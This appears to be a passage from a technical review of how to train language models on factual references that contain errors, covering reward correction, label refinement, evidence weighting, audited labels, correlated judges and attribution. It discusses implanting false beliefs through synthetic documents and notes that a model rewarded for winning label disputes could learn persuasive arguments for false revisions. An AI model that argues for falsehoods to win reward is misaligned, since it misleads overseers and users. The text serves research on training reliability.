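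A single model can also give conflicting results on different tests. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

Most errors in a reference are plausible, more like the claim about the golfer than the one about the law of gravity, so a model could readily absorb them. It might be less likely to absorb an error that appears in only a little text with little variety. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a main reason the implanted facts spread to related tasks. An answer key supplies one short answer to one question, and rewarding that answer gives the model no explanation of why it is true or what follows from it. A single wrong key is therefore more likely to change what the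 model says than what it takes to be true. An error that appears in Wikipedia and on hundreds of websites is more like the synthetic documents, because the model sees it in many different texts. Pretraining may already have made the model take the error to be true, and factuality training would then reward the model for reporting it.

A model might also learn to accept whatever text it receives. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked section, to get them to treat any new fact in that section as if they had learned it in pretraining. On some tests, this worked nearly as well as training on documents about each fact separately, but on others it fell short. The rate of belief kept rising with the number of training facts. If factuality training on supplied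 passages had the same effect, the model would report what it believed to be true, but its beliefs would depend on the passages it was given.

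## Ways to train on a reference that cannot be fully trusted

A developer with a flawed reference can adjust the reward, replace suspect answer keys, give less weight to doubtful verdicts, repair the reference, or reward answers that depend less on the reference being right. Researchers developed most of these remedies for maths problems or unreliable graders. A remedy that doesn't identify which entries are wrong does little against factual errors.

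### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a grader makes random mistakes at known rates, a simple formula can correct its rewards on average. Let TPR again be the chance that a correct answer earns the reward, and FPR the chance that a wrong one does. The developer wants a new reward r′ that averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as a perfect grader's reward would. With r′ = a · r + b, where r is the grader's 1 or 0, this requires

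a · TPR + b = 1

a · FPR + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 1/(TPR − FPR). The second equation then gives b = −FPR/(TPR − FPR), so

r′ = (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For example, if TPR is 80% and FPR is 10%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 for correct answers and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0 for wrong ones. The corrected reward is therefore unbiased, although any single reward can still be wrong.

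*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of correction to language models. It also introduces a version that needs only the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers. A small language model rechecks some of the rejections during training to estimate that rate. Gupta and Joshi put the gain with real graders at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

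Plain GRPO cancels the correction because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number has no effect. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) therefore either skipped the division or divided by an estimate of the standard deviation that perfect grading would have produced. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and corrupted half of the correct answers, so they knew which ones the grader should reject.

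One of their graders accepted only 2% of wrong answers to school maths problems but rejected 39% of correct ones. The correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% with this grader, and Qwen3-0.6B's from 70.9% to 73.2%.

These gains may have little to do with correcting wrong verdicts. If training skips the division and uses the same error rates for every question, the corrected advantage is the old one divided by J, the difference between TPR and FPR. For this grader J is 0.59, so every advantage grows by a factor of 1.7, which is much like taking larger steps and weakening the drift penalty. In a test with artificial noise, the corrected Llama model scored 71.0%, while one trained on perfect verdicts scored 65.7%. Removing noise can't explain why the corrected model beat one trained without any. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also improves generalization,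 but a better step size could have had the same effect.

On a question with a wrong answer key, dividing by J only makes the true answer's negative advantage more negative, which is why the correction failed for Zhu and Kang. Reversing the sign would require the TPR and FPR for that particular question. If all the model's false answers match the wrong key, TPR is 0 and FPR is 1, and the formula becomes r′ = 1 − r. But a developer who knew those rates would know that the key was wrong and could replace it.

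A checking program's errors cluster by problem even when the answer keys are right. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 maths problems with eight answers each and found a correlation of 0.53 between the program's errors on answers to the same problem. Eight verdicts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the clustering may come from differences in problem difficulty, which Xin did not separate out.

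*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does not use error rates. It trains only on answers that the grader confidently rejects, on the grounds that wrongly accepted answers do the most harm. If an entry in the reference were wrong, the model would get no reward for repeating it. But the grader would also confidently reject the true answer, so training would still make the model less likely to give it.

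### Replacing answer keys during training

Yang and colleagues repair the answer keys using the model's own answers. Their method, online label refinement, builds on their finding that early in training the true answer becomes more common even on questions with wrong keys. After about five passes through the training set, the method replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer meets two criteria:

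- its share of the samples has been rising, with a fitted slope above 0.05 per pass;
- it is also the answer that has most often been in the majority on earlier passes.

For example, if the same answer appears in 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of eight samples on successive passes, its share of the samples rises with a slope of 0.0875 per pass, and the answer becomes the new key. Otherwise the original key stays.

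On maths tests, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by 3.6 points when the wrong keys were inactive and by 3.9 when they were active. On tests in other subjects, the gains were 3.3 and 4.6. Individual gains on maths ranged from 0.4 to 8.8 points. With half the keys wrong and active, the score rose from 35.5 to 41.9. A model trained only on its own majority answers reached 36.9, so the original keys were still useful.

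The method can also replace a correct key with a confident but false majority answer. In that experiment, the majority answer was right on more than 90% of the questions the method selected. That is far better than keys that are right half the time, but it might not be good enough for an ordinary question set. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 keys are wrong, the method selects 40% of the questions, and the majority is right on 95% of those. The method then repairs 114 wrong keys but replaces 194 right ones with false answers. The majority would have to be right more than 97% of the time for the method to repair more keys than it spoils. The real damage would probably be smaller, because training with a correct key rewards the true answer and so makes a false majority less likely.

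Facts are also harder for this method than maths, because the true answer has to spread from questions with right keys to questions with wrong ones, and isolated facts give it little chance to do so. Yet an error that is outdated or follows a pattern can pass both tests. If a model learned from other questions to date battles a year late, the late date could become steadily more common and stay in the majority. A model with old knowledge could also overrule a key that someone had just updated.

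Relying on the majority alone is even riskier. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another study, checked labels for a fifth of the problems prevented such a collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

### Weighting claims by their evidence

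*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a grader's verdicts but gives less weight to those that seem unreliable. It tests whether each verdict depends on the evidence. The grader first scores each claim in the model's reasoning against Wikipedia passages, from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported). The program then deletes the most relevant sentence from the passages, and the grader scores the claim again. If the score barely changes, it probably depended on something other than the evidence, such as the wording of the claim.

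With Δ as the size of the change, the verdict's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2))

where 0.16 is the median change on a calibration set. If deleting the sentence moves the score from 0.8 to −0.4, Δ is 1.2 and the weight is 0.99. If the score moves only to 0.76, the weight is 0.35. For the words that state the claim, the answer's overall advantage A becomes

(1 − w) · A + w · s · |A|

where s is the claim's original score. A well-supported claim can therefore gain probability even in an answer that loses overall, and a contradicted one can lose probability in an answer that wins.

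On four hallucination tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 25.4 after this training, compared with 23.6 for the best earlier method and 23.2 for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Removing the reliability weights lowered the average to 24.4. The training requires a second check of every claim, in addition to using GPT-4o to split the reasoning into claims.

The weights address the grader's mistakes, such as judging an architect's nationality by his name, but they don't protect against a wrong entry. If Wikipedia has a false birth year, deleting that sentence removes the support for the year, so the verdict is treated as highly reliable. If the grader instead rejected the false year from memory, deleting the sentence would hardly change its score, and its correct verdict would get less weight. The test may also give too little weight to well-supported facts, because when two sentences state the same fact,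 deleting one leaves the other.

A developer could instead base the weight on the entry, lowering it where another article disagrees or the text is old. That would require information from outside the passage the grader reads.

### Making the reference revisable

When a model disagrees with an answer key, developers usually count it as the model's mistake. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* argues that on difficult questions the disagreement should instead prompt someone to check the key. The underlying paper is Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, which describes a procedure called audit-then-score:

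1. Experts label each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradicted, and record their reasons.
2. A fact-checking model, the challenger, judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it has to submit evidence and a written argument.
3. An auditor compares the challenger's case with the recorded reasons and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. Only then does the challenger get a score, based on the revised labels.

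The researchers tested this on long research reports written by AI systems. Specialists with PhD-level training proposed questions from their own fields and checked the claims in reports on those questions. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9% as they audited three successively stronger challengers.

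The 60.8% score mainly shows that experts overlook subtle errors in long reports. It doesn't measure the accuracy of expert labels in general, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained errors that the researchers had planted. A person who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. Among the ordinary claims in the test set, 73% were supported, so experts who tend to accept claims would do better on those.

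The first round of audits also shows where the procedure fails. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

| Before the audit | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and challenger both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, challenger right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, challenger wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The challenger led the experts to correct 32 wrong labels and abandon only four correct ones. But the audit fixed none of the claims that both the experts and the challenger had got wrong, and in practice many of these would never come up for review, because nobody disagrees about them.

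Building the set of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. Auditing took about a third of the experts' time on the test set. Auditing a random half of the disputes still brought accuracy to 85.3% by the last round. When models audited each other, the audited labels were more accurate than those of the model under audit.

On a training set, the method would concentrate human effort on questions where the model and the key disagree. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 questions, 3% wrong keys and a model that errs on 10%, the key alone is wrong on 270 questions and the model alone on 970. Auditing all 1,240 at 25 minutes each would take about 520 hours and could uncover 270 of the 300 wrong keys, though short factual questions should take less time than claims from research reports. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy for wrong references other than rechecking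 them.

In training, unlike in testing, a model that earns a reward whenever the auditor accepts its challenge can learn to write persuasive arguments for false revisions. A developer can reduce this risk by using a separate model as challenger and giving the trained model no reward for winning disputes. Huang and colleagues expect labels to drift towards the challenger's tendencies even without this incentive, and plan a new expert review whenever revisions exceed 5% of the labels.

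### Combining several sources

Comparing sources is an easier way to find errors. If three encyclopedias each get 3% of facts wrong, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong about the same fact 0.0027% of the time (0.03³). At least two are wrong 0.26% of the time, so following the majority removes more than 90% of the errors.

Copying undoes much of this benefit. Suppose a fifth of each encyclopedia's errors come from one source that all three copied. All three then share an error on at least 0.6% of entries, more than 200 times as often as if their errors were independent. The majority is wrong on about 0.8% of entries, which is still better than the 3% for a single encyclopedia, but adding more encyclopedias that copy the same source cannot bring it below 0.6%.

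Researchers have measured this effect in panels of language models that act as graders. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. However many such models join the panel, it can't be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

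The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

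Judges on other panels also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that two judges trained in the same way from different random starting points shared more errors than different models did on average. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel did not, probably because voting helps most when no judge is much better than the rest. Judges in SynthAVE shared more errors within a model family than across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

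These figures are for judges, but the formula also applies to encyclopedias and any other sources whose errors are correlated. Wikipedia, a translation of Wikipedia and a Grokipedia article based on it may amount to little more than one source. A birth register and a newspaper from the time are better checks because their information did not come from Wikipedia.

A developer could reward an answer only where three independent sources agree, and leave the other questions out of training. This would exclude most questions about obscure people and places, which rarely have that many sources. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is current, because sources that were all correct in 2020 may all still list the same former minister.

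### Rewarding confidence, abstention and attribution

The remaining remedies keep the reference unchanged and change what counts as a good answer. One is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, using the squared-error score described earlier for contested claims. If 3% of keys are wrong and the model can't predict which, its best policy on facts it knows perfectly is to state 97% confidence, which is a small and fairly honest distortion. But if the same questions come up repeatedly, the model can learn which of its answers will be marked wrong, and its stated confidence in those true answers will fall towards zero.

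In preliminary experiments on forecasting, where later events supply the reference, training with the squared-error reward made models better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Training by imitation made their calibration worse.

The benefits did not reliably transfer between measures of truth-seeking, such as avoiding confirmation bias and not shaping answers to please. In about half of the tests, training on one measure failed to improve another or made it worse. Training on the other measures never improved forecasting accuracy. One reward that did transfer well gave the model credit for each consideration it shared with a human-written answer, with no penalty for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. This reward suits an unreliable reference because the model isn't penalized for disagreeing with it. However, combining it with the forecasting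 reward worked poorly. Because gains in one area may not transfer to another, a developer who wants a model that is calibrated about history as well as elections should test it on both.

Rewarding "I don't know" discourages guessing, but it can make wrong answer keys more harmful. Suppose the key is wrong, and in eight attempts the model gives the true answer six times and says "I don't know" twice. If abstaining earns nothing, all eight rewards are 0 and the question has no effect on training. If abstaining earns 0.5, as in Yue and Vance's experiments, the two abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the six true answers get −0.58. The model learns to withhold a fact it knows, even though it never produced the answer in the key.

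Attributing a claim to its source avoids this problem. "According to Wikipedia's April 2023 copy, 70 Pine Street has 70 floors" is true if the copy gives that figure, however many floors the building has. A grader can verify the sentence from the reference alone, so the reward no longer favors a falsehood over the truth. For a disputed claim, the best available answer is often to state who holds which view.

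But readers usually want to know about the building, not about Wikipedia. With attribution, they have to decide for themselves whether the source is right. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited source can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A developer could limit attribution to entries that an audit or a comparison of sources has flagged, and let the model state the rest without attribution.

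### Which remedy fits which fault

The table includes dated questions, the remedy described earlier for facts that change.

| Remedy | Wrong entries | Outdated entries | Contested claims | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | No help; it corrects random grading errors | No help | No help | Needs checked answers to estimate error rates |
| Online label refinement | Helps if many keys are wrong and questions share a method | May restore the old answer | Turns the model's majority view into the key | Can overwrite right keys |
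| Weighting by evidence | No help; it reduces the grader's own errors | No help | Little help | A second check of every claim |
| Revisable reference | Best fit, unless challenger and auditor share the error | Good, if audits continue | Good, if "inconclusive" is an allowed label | Expert time; persuasive false challenges |
| Independent sources | Good for scattered errors, poor for copied ones | Only if the sources are recent | Reveals the dispute but doesn't settle it | Excludes obscure subjects |
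| Dated questions | No help | Best fit | Helps only if the dispute is about timing | Someone must record the dates |
| Stated confidence | Limits the harm from errors the model can't predict | Limited help | Reports how sources divide, not what is true | Gains may not carry over to other subjects |
| Credit for abstaining | Can teach refusal of known facts | The same risk | Avoids taking sides but tells the reader little | Lost answers |
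| Attribution | Keeps the answer true but doesn't fix the entry | The same, if the answer gives the source's date | Best fit | Makes settled facts sound doubtful |
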